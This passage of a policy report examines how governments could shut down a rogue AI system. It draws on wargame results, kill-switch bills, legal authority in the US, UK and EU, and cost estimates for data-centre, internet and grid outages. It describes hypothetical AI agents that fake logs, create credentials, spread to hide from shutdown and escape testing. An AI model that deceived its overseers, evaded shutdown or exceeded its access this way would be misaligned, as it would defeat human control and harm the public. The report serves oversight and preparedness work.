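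The players also made resilient infrastructure one of their three main priorities, along with faster analysis of AI systems and a detailed response plan. They wanted backups for finance, food and health care because they thought the AI agents might already have crippled the existing systems. Gruetzemacher wants similar backups, but mainly so that people can survive the government's own shutdown. If backups reduce the harm from an AI attack and from a shutdown equally, they may not change the threshold for ordering a shutdown.

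### Waiting to learn who did it

In the first turn, the players could not settle on a response without attribution, meaning knowing who was behind the attack. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should treat it as an act of war and try to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks, which a government can't easily ask for while mobilising against China.

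The threat was clearly real, since 26 people were already dead, but doubt about who was responsible can still prevent a shutdown. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 40% chance that China is responsible, a 30% chance that terrorists are, and a 30% chance that a rogue AI is. If a shutdown helps only against a rogue AI, and is worth ordering only when the chance of one is at least 40%, the leader should not order it yet. A measure with the same benefits and downsides that works against all three would be worth ordering immediately, because it is certain to help.

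The players looked for measures of this second kind, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The name slightly overstates their harmlessness, since isolating a data centre hurts its customers whoever the attacker is. But these measures let a government start containing an AI system before it knows that an AI is responsible. Cutting power to a large region would not qualify, because a blackout would weaken a country that might be about to fight China.

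The Republic of Agora (2025) republished a report on cyberattack exercises in which attribution also caused delay. In the China and Russia scenarios, uncertainty about the attacker kept players from retaliating quickly. One player said they needed to "hurry up and wait", stalling for time while also taking forceful action. A country can disconnect its own computers without knowing who attacked it, so attribution should delay a shutdown at home less than it delays a counterattack. Attribution matters more when containment depends on other countries, which will want to know why they should switch off their own networks.

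Uncertainty sometimes made the RAND players less cautious. They said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive measures, including disruptive ones. In the vaccine experiments, missing information made people hold back. The deaths in Los Angeles may explain the difference, because doing nothing no longer looked safe. If so, the exercises provide little evidence of how officials would respond to a warning that arrives before anyone has been hurt.

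In the second turn, the players knew that AI agents were behind the attack, and they all wanted to strike back. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. But many thought the agents had already spread too far for any response to work well. In one run, players also said the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would need to coordinate a response. This resembles the earlier example in which a leader becomes surer of the threat while a shutdown becomes less able to stop it. However, the researchers wrote both the confirmation and the spread into the scenario, so this isn't independent evidence that a real emergency would go this way.

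### A worldwide shutdown that came too late

In another game, held in Washington, the players did order an extreme shutdown. The game was based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and the players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI system went rogue in a way nobody could miss. According to one player, the players shut the system down internationally and unplugged all the servers, but this took a few months. By then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would probably expand its power again.

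If the account is accurate, neither cost nor doubt stopped these players from giving the order. They had a clear warning, and the delay came in carrying out the order. But the account is one person's memory of one game, and the players themselves judged at the end that they had lost. It is also much easier to unplug the world's servers in a game, where nobody depends on them.

The players had also switched off every AI system that might have helped them find or fight the rogue one, a loss that stocks of food would not reduce. In all four Robot Insurgency runs, at least some players thought that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably require AI. A government that relies on AI for its cyberdefence may therefore have good military reasons to hesitate before switching everything off. It could reduce that problem by keeping some defensive systems on isolated hardware, if it were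 confident that the rogue AI had not reached them.

### Political costs in the European exercises

The best recent evidence about officials comes from exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND Europe organised them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members dealing with criminals who used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival company released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so the government lost most of its influence over how people used the technology.

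The officials debated whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem when they could have been responding. They wanted to agree in advance on what would turn an AI incident into a crisis. They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Better food reserves would not have helped them classify the incident or assess the model any faster.

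Blame was a more explicit concern here than in the American exercises. The fictional government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so intervening meant admitting its own failure and acting against a valuable national asset. A real government that has promoted an AI company could have the same reasons to wait, even if a shutdown would do the public little harm. However, FlowGPT was a tool that criminals misused, and the company still controlled it. Officials might find it easier to act against a system that nobody controlled, since they could present the company as another victim.

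Rivalry between countries gives leaders another reason to hesitate. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report six runs of a simulation about a Chinese programme to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow China down or speed up American development. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. If leaders fear that a shutdown would hand the lead to a rival, an agreement that both countries will stop together would reassure them more than generators would.

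In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. The players faced a similar tension as they debated whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them, and weighed security against scientific and commercial progress. They wanted early warning more than any other capability.

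### What governments have rehearsed

Governments hold much larger exercises for more familiar emergencies. In June 2026, more than 5,000 people took part in a two-day European exercise about cyberattacks on ports and railways (Digital Watch, *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*, 2026). They practised keeping essential services going while trains and cargo were stopped. That practice would also be useful if a government had to cause the disruption itself.

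Exercises about AI have been smaller. In its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, covers two that it held with companies and foreign governments. The first, in June 2024, lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 experts to practise sharing information about threats, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, worked with a think tank on a workshop that led to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026). In October, Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026) reported that AI companies are preparing for the political consequences of a disaster.

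Among the smaller exercises, one held in Washington in April 2025 most closely resembled an early, ambiguous warning. Players received uncertain intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the questions they struggled with, such as how to verify the reports and what response would be proportionate, but not what they decided. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all.

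### Why the exercises can't settle the question

Players in a two-hour game can't lose an election or cause a death, so they may be bolder than real leaders, or more careless about evidence. RAND also invited many of the officials who played because they worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, so they may have been more willing than an ordinary cabinet to believe that an AI system had gone rogue.

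The record of what they did is also limited. Notetakers wrote down the discussions, and analysts then picked out the issues on which the players' judgements seemed to depend. The researchers report that "many" or "some" players held a view, but not how sure they were or how long they took. They also adjusted the scenario between runs, so a difference between two groups could come from the players or from the changes to the scenario.

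RAND could learn more from the notes it already has. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, and writes that each run yields data on "moments of hesitation". Researchers could use the notes from the rogue AI runs to record when someone first proposed a shutdown, how long the group took to accept it, and which objection came first. They would still lack the most important comparison, between shutdowns with different costs, because every group in the Robot Insurgency runs faced a shutdown of unknown cost.

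### An exercise that would test the claim

Smith and colleagues plan to let some future players attribute the attack quickly, or to give them better-protected infrastructure. If they also assigned players to the different versions at random, this would come close to a test of Gruetzemacher's claim. Wargame researchers have used random assignment before. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compares human experts with language models, describes a game about a crisis near Taiwan in which each team was randomly given an accurate or inaccurate AI weapon and a well or poorly trained crew.

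In a simulated shutdown decision, every player could receive the same reports of an AI system that will kill 100,000 people if the threat is real. A national shutdown would prevent half of those deaths. Half of the players, chosen at random, would read that the shutdown itself would kill 20,000 people. The rest would read that it would kill 5,000, because the country had stored food, fuel and medicine. The briefing would have to state that these stores would not save anyone from the AI system, or players might assume that they also reduced the threat.

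The players would then get daily updates in which the threat became more likely. Each day they would privately write down whether they would order the shutdown and the lowest probability at which they would do so. Under the cost-loss rule, that probability should be about 40% in the first group and 10% in the second. If both groups waited for near-certainty, something other than cost would be holding them back. Players with the same briefing would meet and decide together only after answering privately, since one confident person can sway the others.

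A second random split could test whether fear of blame affects decisions. Half of each group would learn at the start that they would have to defend their decision by name at a mock public hearing, with questions from real journalists. If fear of blame is the main obstacle, the hearing should change decisions more than the death toll does. Each player should also face a second case in which a software fault causes the alarm. Otherwise, researchers would count every quick shutdown as a success and miss any increase in unnecessary ones.

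Suppose that by a given day 40% of the high-cost group would have ordered the shutdown, compared with 70% of the low-cost group. An experiment would need about 84 players to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and about 350 to detect a difference half as large. The Viral Uplift exercises involved 119 people, so an experiment with 84 is realistic. Testing whether the hearing matters more when the shutdown is costly would take several times as many players.

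People may believe a sentence in an exercise briefing more readily than a real minister's assurance that the country is ready. The researchers could test this by telling some of the low-cost group that the figure of 5,000 deaths came from a desk study, and the rest that it came from a drill in which a whole region lived without power for a week. If only those told about the drill acted sooner, governments would need to demonstrate their resilience as well as pay for it.

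## Laws and official plans: who can order a shutdown today

Players in the American exercises doubted that their government could order a large shutdown, and American law supports their doubt. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could today cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control both quickly and lawfully. They considered a moderately dangerous system running at an identifiable site in the United States, which should be one of the easier cases.

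### What American officials could do now

Officials would probably start by asking the developer to shut its model down, since a developer that still controls its model can do so without a legal order. Companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to show US authorities their new AI tools, as DW reports, so officials know whom to call.

If the companies refuse, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. Going to court could take long enough for the AI system to copy itself elsewhere, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). But a federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order on the day someone asks for it, without hearing the other side, and the order can last up to 14 days. The government would still need a legal claim against someone able to carry out the order.

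That could be hard in the Brown group's example of the mid-sized firm whose agent runs in a leased data centre and sends back false logs. The agent also creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach, and it extracts payments that it calls consulting fees. In court, the firm could produce logs that showed nothing wrong, and the original developer could truthfully say it had no control over the agent. The data centre's operator could stop the agent, but a judge would have to order the operator, which isn't accused of anything, to cut off a paying customer on disputed evidence.

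In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five leading AI companies to freeze the development of the most advanced models (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). The same month, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Both cases are pending. The first concerns future models and the second concerns past harm, so neither shows how fast a judge would act against a system that was still running.

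Electricity law provides even less authority for a shutdown. According to Heatmap News, the law's drafters did not foresee a need to disconnect an industrial site suddenly, or that something happening inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. The US government can direct data centres when electricity is short. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told those on the East Coast to use their backup generators, leaving more grid power for air conditioning (Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). But that measure is meant to keep the computers running. To stop a rogue AI, someone would have to shut off the generators and batteries as well as the grid supply.

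Officials may also have trouble finding where a rogue AI is running. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites where one could run are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those where it could have been trained.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill that has not become law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

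The decision would belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the cybersecurity agency, and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary could issue an order after determining that one of these had occurred outside structured testing:

- The AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
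- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It did something its developer or operator had not intended, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It pursued a goal its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one of these requires damage, so the secretary could act against a system that was still spreading quietly. This avoids the main weakness of a rule based on past harm. But the secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", and the bill sets no standard of proof. A secretary who was 40% sure might reasonably doubt that this was enough for a determination, and wait, even though 40% can be enough to justify acting under the cost-loss rule. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*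 (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which suggests something more preventive than the bill provides.

The bill's loss-of-control clause is also very broad because it sets no minimum level of harm. Colgan and colleagues use a narrower definition, from the 2025 RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* by Somani, Friedman, Wu and others, that requires potentially catastrophic consequences. Under the bill, an AI office assistant that loosened one of its own safety restrictions to finish a task could qualify, though the secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

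The exception for testing could also cause disputes. The OpenAI models that hacked another company in July were undergoing tests when they escaped. A company in that position could argue that the incident was part of structured testing and therefore exempt. The government could reply that a test is no longer structured once the model attacks a real business, but it would lose time arguing.

An order could require a company to stop running its system, cut off users' access or suspend particular accounts. It would apply only to a company that operates the system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop.

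These limits probably exclude the Brown example. The mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from its agent. The original developer may earn that much from the model, but it doesn't control the adapted copy. The data centre's operator and the local utility would be covered only if they also ran a large AI business. The secretary could widen the definitions, which the bill requires the department to update within 90 days and every year after that. Without such a change, the Act would apply mainly to large companies that can already stop their own models. It would give the government no general power over networks or the grid, so it would not authorise an extreme shutdown.

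The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in effect meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and provides no compensation, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The maximum daily fine is 4% of yearly AI revenue for a company that barely qualifies, and 0.04% for one with $50 billion in AI revenue, so a very large company might decide to pay. The secretary could then ask the attorney general to sue, which would put the dispute back in court.

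The reporting deadline would matter more in a fast-moving emergency. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but in the earlier example of a spreading system, a shutdown would no longer avert any harm after five days.

One provision would directly reduce the collateral damage from a shutdown. In writing the rules, the department would have to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, similar to the fallbacks O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023. The department would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

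### The other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy was due to introduce a competing kill switch bill in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it or on two other AI bills in the Senate. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

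*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that were before Congress in early December. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Blocking a release is much easier than stopping a system that has escaped, because nobody depends on the model yet and the developer still has it.

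The SAFE AI proposal comes closest to an emergency power. Its sponsors want authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (2026) objects that this standard depends on judgement and that the summaries of the proposal don't specify what evidence would meet it. Officials would have to decide what evidence is enough during the emergency itself.

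In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that revived the idea of a kill switch, two years after he vetoed one (Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order is in force, but it only tells state agencies to develop proposals. One idea considered that month was making companies build an emergency shutoff. By November the proposals went further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state itself be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

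That power would apply when a company refused to contain its own system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Companies would have to show that they could shut their models down, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", but legislators can't propose new bills until they return on 7 December. The published recommendations don't specify what counts as an emergency, how long an order could last or who would pay for a mistake.

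| Measure | Who decides | What they could do | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Order a large AI company to restrict or stop its system | Introduced, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | New Commerce regulator | Stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Refuse to approve a model's release | Proposed, not law |
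| FRONTIER Act | New Commerce regulator | Block dangerous models | Proposed, not law |
| California's executive order | Governor | Direct agencies to develop proposals | In force, with no shutdown power |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Order an immediate shutdown if a company refuses to act | No bill yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | In force |
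| UK last-resort power | The state | Shut down AI in an emergency | Rejected by the government |

### Britain and the European Union

In September 2026 the British government rejected a call from Parliament for a "last-resort power" that the state could use against a rogue AI. The Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). One argument for this position is that a British order would achieve little if the system were running abroad.

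This is partly right. If a tenth of a rogue AI's copies ran in Britain and the rest could do the same damage without them, closing every British data centre would prevent almost none of the harm. It would not be worth the cost, even if the threat were certain.

Most copies of an AI system might be abroad, so a government shouldn't rely on a national shutdown power, but it still has reasons to have one. A system might run mostly in Britain, for example if a British firm had adapted a model and rented space for it near London. Measures that protect the targets also help wherever the copies are. A water company that disconnects its control systems from the internet is safer from attackers in any country. And if every country declined to prepare because most of the copies might be elsewhere, none could contribute to a joint shutdown. A government will be more persuasive in asking other countries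 to switch off their machines if it can switch off its own.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers general emergency powers. They can make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious harm, including through the loss of energy or communications, if the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. A government could probably use the Act against a rogue AI, but lawyers would be applying it to computers for the first time during the emergency. Ministers didn't use it even for the 2020 lockdowns, relying on public health law instead.

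The European Union has a power written specifically for AI. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. It may discuss the matter with the provider first, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power suits a dangerous product that its maker can still withdraw, but it would be much less useful against copies the maker no longer controls.

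### How legal doubt causes delay

Legal doubt can change a leader's decision even when the leader believes the warning. In the earlier example of a spreading system, a two-day dispute over authority would raise the threshold for the expensive shutdown from 40% to 67%, so the order may no longer be worthwhile by the time lawyers confirm it is legal.

Doubt about legal authority also adds to the blame for a false alarm, because critics can call a needless shutdown illegal as well as foolish. Similar worry about liability may have delayed the evacuation of New Orleans.

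A president or prime minister facing a threat to millions of people might act first and deal with the courts later, but would still depend on others to carry out the order. A utility manager told by telephone to cut power to a district with two hospitals will want the order in writing and will ask who is liable if a patient dies. A law protecting people who obey such an order in good faith could reduce the delay at almost no cost.

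Weak authority over small shutdowns may also make extreme ones more likely. If officials can't quickly stop one agent in one leased data centre, it may spread to thousands of machines, and the government may then have to consider cutting off a region. Gruetzemacher's proposal is meant to make that decision easier. Legal power to shut down a single building could sometimes prevent the need for that decision, and would cost much less than feeding a country through a blackout.

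### The danger of a clear power

Governments could misuse a shutdown power or use it too readily. An expert quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* warns that people can abuse the authority for political or commercial ends if it is too concentrated, but that it becomes useless in a crisis if too many people share it.

The AI Kill Switch Act is vulnerable to the first of these problems. The president appoints and can dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security. A secretary who wanted to punish a company for criticising the administration could look for an unintended goal in its model's behaviour, declare a loss-of-control scenario and order a shutdown. The company would have to appeal to the same secretary, who could defeat the appeal by ignoring it. The appeals court might eventually overturn the order, but the company's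 customers could have left by then. The threat of an order might alone silence other companies.

State powers raise a similar concern. Several of the largest AI companies are in California, so a shutdown ordered by the state could cut off users across the country. Newsom, whom many expect to run for president, attacked Donald Trump's AI policy when he announced the recommendations. That doesn't make the proposal bad, but a shutdown order in an election year would look partisan to many Americans even if the danger were real. Companies and operators whose help the government needs may be slower to cooperate if they suspect a political motive.

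Another objection is that the switch itself would be dangerous, as the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims in its title. A hacker or a rogue AI that gained control of a kill switch could turn off systems that hospitals or air traffic controllers rely on. This objection seems exaggerated when applied to the House bill, under which each company would operate its own shutdown mechanism, as companies can already do. It would be much stronger against a single government system that could switch off every company's models remotely.

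The House bill contains some safeguards. The secretary's order must be proportionate, and the secretary must report the reasons for it to Congress. The company must preserve the model and its records for investigators. TechRound's expert also wants a clear record of why officials stopped a model.

The most useful addition would be an expiry date. An order could take effect immediately and lapse after a week unless a judge extended it, so the review would not delay the initial response. Officials may not be able to verify within a week that every copy of the AI is gone, so a judge could accept fairly weak evidence for the first extension and require more each time. This would make it hard to keep a rival's business closed for months on a pretext, while still allowing a long shutdown for a real threat.

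Companies would resist a shutdown less if they knew the government would compensate them if the order proved mistaken. Congress helped the airlines after the government grounded flights in 2001. But compensation is hard to design, because if the money came from the budget of the department that gave the order, its officials would have another reason to hesitate. A separate national fund would avoid this problem.

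### What a working plan would contain

Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to stop it. Even a perfect version of the House bill would leave most of the second problem unsolved.

Bureau of AI's advice to companies would also suit governments. It recommends writing down the observable events that should move an incident up to the next level, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and naming a decision-maker and a deputy for each level. It also advises companies to record how to disable each important system, how long this takes and what would stop working. It then recommends rehearsing the procedure, first on paper and then in a live drill, and recording what went wrong.

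For the leased data centre, that would mean keeping an up-to-date list of sites that can run an advanced model, and a night-time contact at each operator, utility and network carrier. Government lawyers would have draft court papers ready, including an instruction to shut off the backup power. Officials would also know which other customers shared the building. If a hospital kept its records system there, the hospital could move it beforehand, or the operator could put it on a separate circuit.

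A list of what a shutdown would disable would also give a leader the estimate of side effects that RAND's players asked for. A leader who knows which hospitals will be disabled can send them generators beforehand.

The plan would also have to cover how the shutdown ends. It should state what investigators must check before the power comes back, who can approve a partial restart and which services restart first. California's recommendations and the House bill leave all of this to be decided later, as Britain's governments did with the end of the 2020 lockdown.

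## Cost studies: what a shutdown would damage and how preparation reduces it

Even with a plan and clear legal authority, a leader would want to know how much harm a shutdown would do. Nobody has measured this for an AI emergency. The nearest evidence comes from data centre failures, government-ordered internet shutdowns, and blackouts. The estimates vary more than a thousandfold, depending on how much infrastructure stops.

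| What stops for a day | Estimated loss | Method |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-megawatt data centre | $12–36 million | Value of the missing electricity |
| Iran's connection to the global internet | $30–40 million | Digital economy's share of national output |
| Power for 23% of Americans | $16.5 billion | Model of trade between industries |
| Power for 66% of Americans | $41.5 billion | Model of trade between industries |

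These figures count lost business, not deaths, and they are only good enough for comparing rough sizes.

### One data centre or cloud region

Economists often estimate the cost of a power cut by multiplying the electricity customers didn't receive by what each unit was worth to them, known as the value of lost load. *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (Oughton, Renton and colleagues, 2025) gives an example range of $5,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. At those values, a 100-megawatt data centre that stopped for a day would go without 2,400 megawatt-hours, a loss of $12 million to $36 million.

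The true figure could be far outside that range, because it depends on what the computers were doing. A site that only trains new AI models could close for a day with little harm to anyone but its owner. By contrast, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, in September 2025 took more than 600 public systems offline, and about a week later officials had restored fewer than a fifth of them. The fire also destroyed a large store of civil servants' files that had no copy elsewhere.

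Shutting down a cloud region, a group of data centres that serves one area, would cost more. In 2018 the insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR estimated that American businesses would lose about $7 billion to $15 billion if one of the three largest cloud providers went down for three to six days. Losing one region should cost less than losing a whole provider, but companies have since moved much more of their work to the cloud.

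### A national internet cut

Iran's government cut the country off from the global internet twice in 2026, the second time from 1 March to 26 May. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that, at the lowest point, only about 1% of the usual number of Iranian computers were visible from abroad.

*The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (ASL19, 2026) sets out the usual way to estimate a shutdown's cost, which is to multiply daily national output by the digital economy's share of it. Iran's national output is $371.2 billion a year, or about $1.02 billion a day. The digital economy accounts for about 4% of this, so a day without the internet costs about $40 million. Iran's communications ministry estimated $32 million to $38 million, depending on the exchange rate. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, put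 the figure at more than $37 million, according to the University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever*.

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because NetBlocks also estimates what a country loses when its digital economy goes offline, and the ministry hasn't explained its calculation. Multiplying output by the digital share assumes that every online business stops completely and every other business carries on as normal. Neither happened in Iran. An economist told DW that online businesses lost an estimated 50 to 90% of their revenue and that the shutdown affected about 70% of all businesses.

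Some of the published figures also contradict each other. Abbas Ashtiani, an official in Iran's computer trade association, put the loss at $30 million to $35 million a day in bne IntelliNews' *Iran’s internet curbs cost digital economy $1bn since late February* (2026), but at $10 million to $15 million in Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*. Both articles give a total of about $1 billion after roughly 50 days, or about $20 million a day, which is outside both ranges. ASL19 treats an estimate given to Iran's Chamber of Commerce, $70 million to $80 million a day, as the total loss, while RFE/RL treats it as the indirect loss alone.

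In 2021 the authorities in Rajasthan, India, shut down the internet for a day to prevent cheating in an exam. In *Free Discontinuity Regression*, Gunsilius and Van Dijcke (2023) used anonymised phone data to compare activity around businesses on either side of the shutdown's boundary, and found 25 to 35% less activity on the disconnected side. If Iran's whole economy shrank by the same proportion, it would lose about $250 million to $360 million a day, six to nine times the usual estimate.

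That estimate is probably too high. Phone activity near a shop isn't the same as sales, and a customer who stayed at home may have come back the next day. People near the boundary could also cross it to shop where their phones worked, which would exaggerate the difference. But the study suggests that the usual method misses a lot of harm outside the digital economy.

### A wide power cut

The largest estimates come from research on solar storms, which can knock out power grids. Oughton and colleagues describe an American study from 2017 that used an input-output model, a table of what each industry buys from the others. If a blackout closes a steelworks, the table shows how much steel its customers will lack. For a blackout affecting two-thirds of the population, the model estimates a loss of $41.5 billion a day in the United States and another $7 billion abroad. The American loss was about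 four-fifths of what the country then produced in a day. On average, about 49% of the losses came directly from the lack of power. The rest came from broken supply chains, which would hurt many businesses that still had power.

Input-output models can overstate the cost of long outages because they assume that firms can't easily find other suppliers. Oughton and colleagues suggest using them for an upper bound, and using models in which prices change and businesses adapt for a lower bound. But the value of lost load can give an even higher figure. Americans use about 11.5 million megawatt-hours of electricity a day, and losing two-thirds of that for one day would cost $38 billion to $115 billion at the values above, a roughly threefold range.

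Real blackouts have been smaller. The August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States cost $4 billion to $10 billion. The epidemiologists Anderson and Bell estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, which had about 8 million people. At the same rate, a blackout affecting two-thirds of Americans would kill about 2,500 people in its first day or two. This is a crude extrapolation from one hot city, but a leader would need some estimate of deaths, which a loss of $41.5 billion doesn't provide.

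### Why long shutdowns cost more per day

A shutdown that lasts twice as long can do far more than twice the damage. Oughton and colleagues cite estimates of €5.7 billion for a three-day blackout in major European cities and $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion for a long blackout on the American East Coast. They find a short blackout more plausible than a long one after a solar storm, because operators or automatic equipment would take the most vulnerable machinery offline before it burned out and could restart the grid within days. An AI shutdown would also leave the machinery intact. But if the power had to stay off until investigators verified that every copy of the AI was gone, the country could still suffer a long blackout.

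The damage from a shutdown grows over time because reserves run out. Hospitals have fuel for their generators, shops have food on the shelves and businesses have some cash. A shutdown is mostly an inconvenience until these are gone, and then patients die and firms close permanently. In Iran, ASL19 expected more small firms to close permanently as the internet shutdown went on. The Chamber of Commerce estimated that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small online businesses faced ruin and that only about 3% of digital workers had insurance, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day*.

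Suppose a shutdown does 1 unit of harm a day while reserves last, and 4 units a day afterwards. If reserves last four days, a three-day shutdown does 3 units of harm and a six-day shutdown does 12. If the government extends the reserves to seven days, the harm from a six-day shutdown falls by half, from 12 units to 6, but the harm from a two-week shutdown falls by only about a fifth, from 44 to 35.

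The value of a stockpile therefore depends on how quickly investigators can declare the system gone. A government that has prepared for one week but expects the search to take a month has barely reduced the damage a shutdown would do, and faster verification might help it more than extra supplies. The damage also depends on the season. Gruetzemacher points out that cold countries are especially vulnerable to losing natural gas in midwinter.

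### Measures that would reach the whole world

The most drastic measures might do enormous harm and still fail. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three such measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world.

The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that their electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer considers the effect on computers highly uncertain, because buildings would shield many of them. The pulse could badly damage power grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for the start of an attack. Using it would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back, because if the AI survived on protected machines, people would have to fight it without power or telephones.

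The second option is to shut down the global internet. This would disrupt finance, public safety and the control systems of essential industries. Vermeer doubts that it would fully work, because the internet has many alternative routes and a capable AI might find ones that people don't use. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove it while coordinating without the internet. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the paper for RAND, argues that authorities could disrupt an AI without a complete shutdown, but accepts that the AI would probably keep spreading.

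The third is to release specialised AI programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer thinks these would do less damage to infrastructure and might be more likely to work, but they are speculative and could themselves escape control.

Vermeer does not estimate the cost of any of these options, and concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. Resilience can't make those tools reliable. Vermeer recommends that governments plan joint action in advance, which could allow many local and national responses with less collateral damage.

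### Smaller cuts

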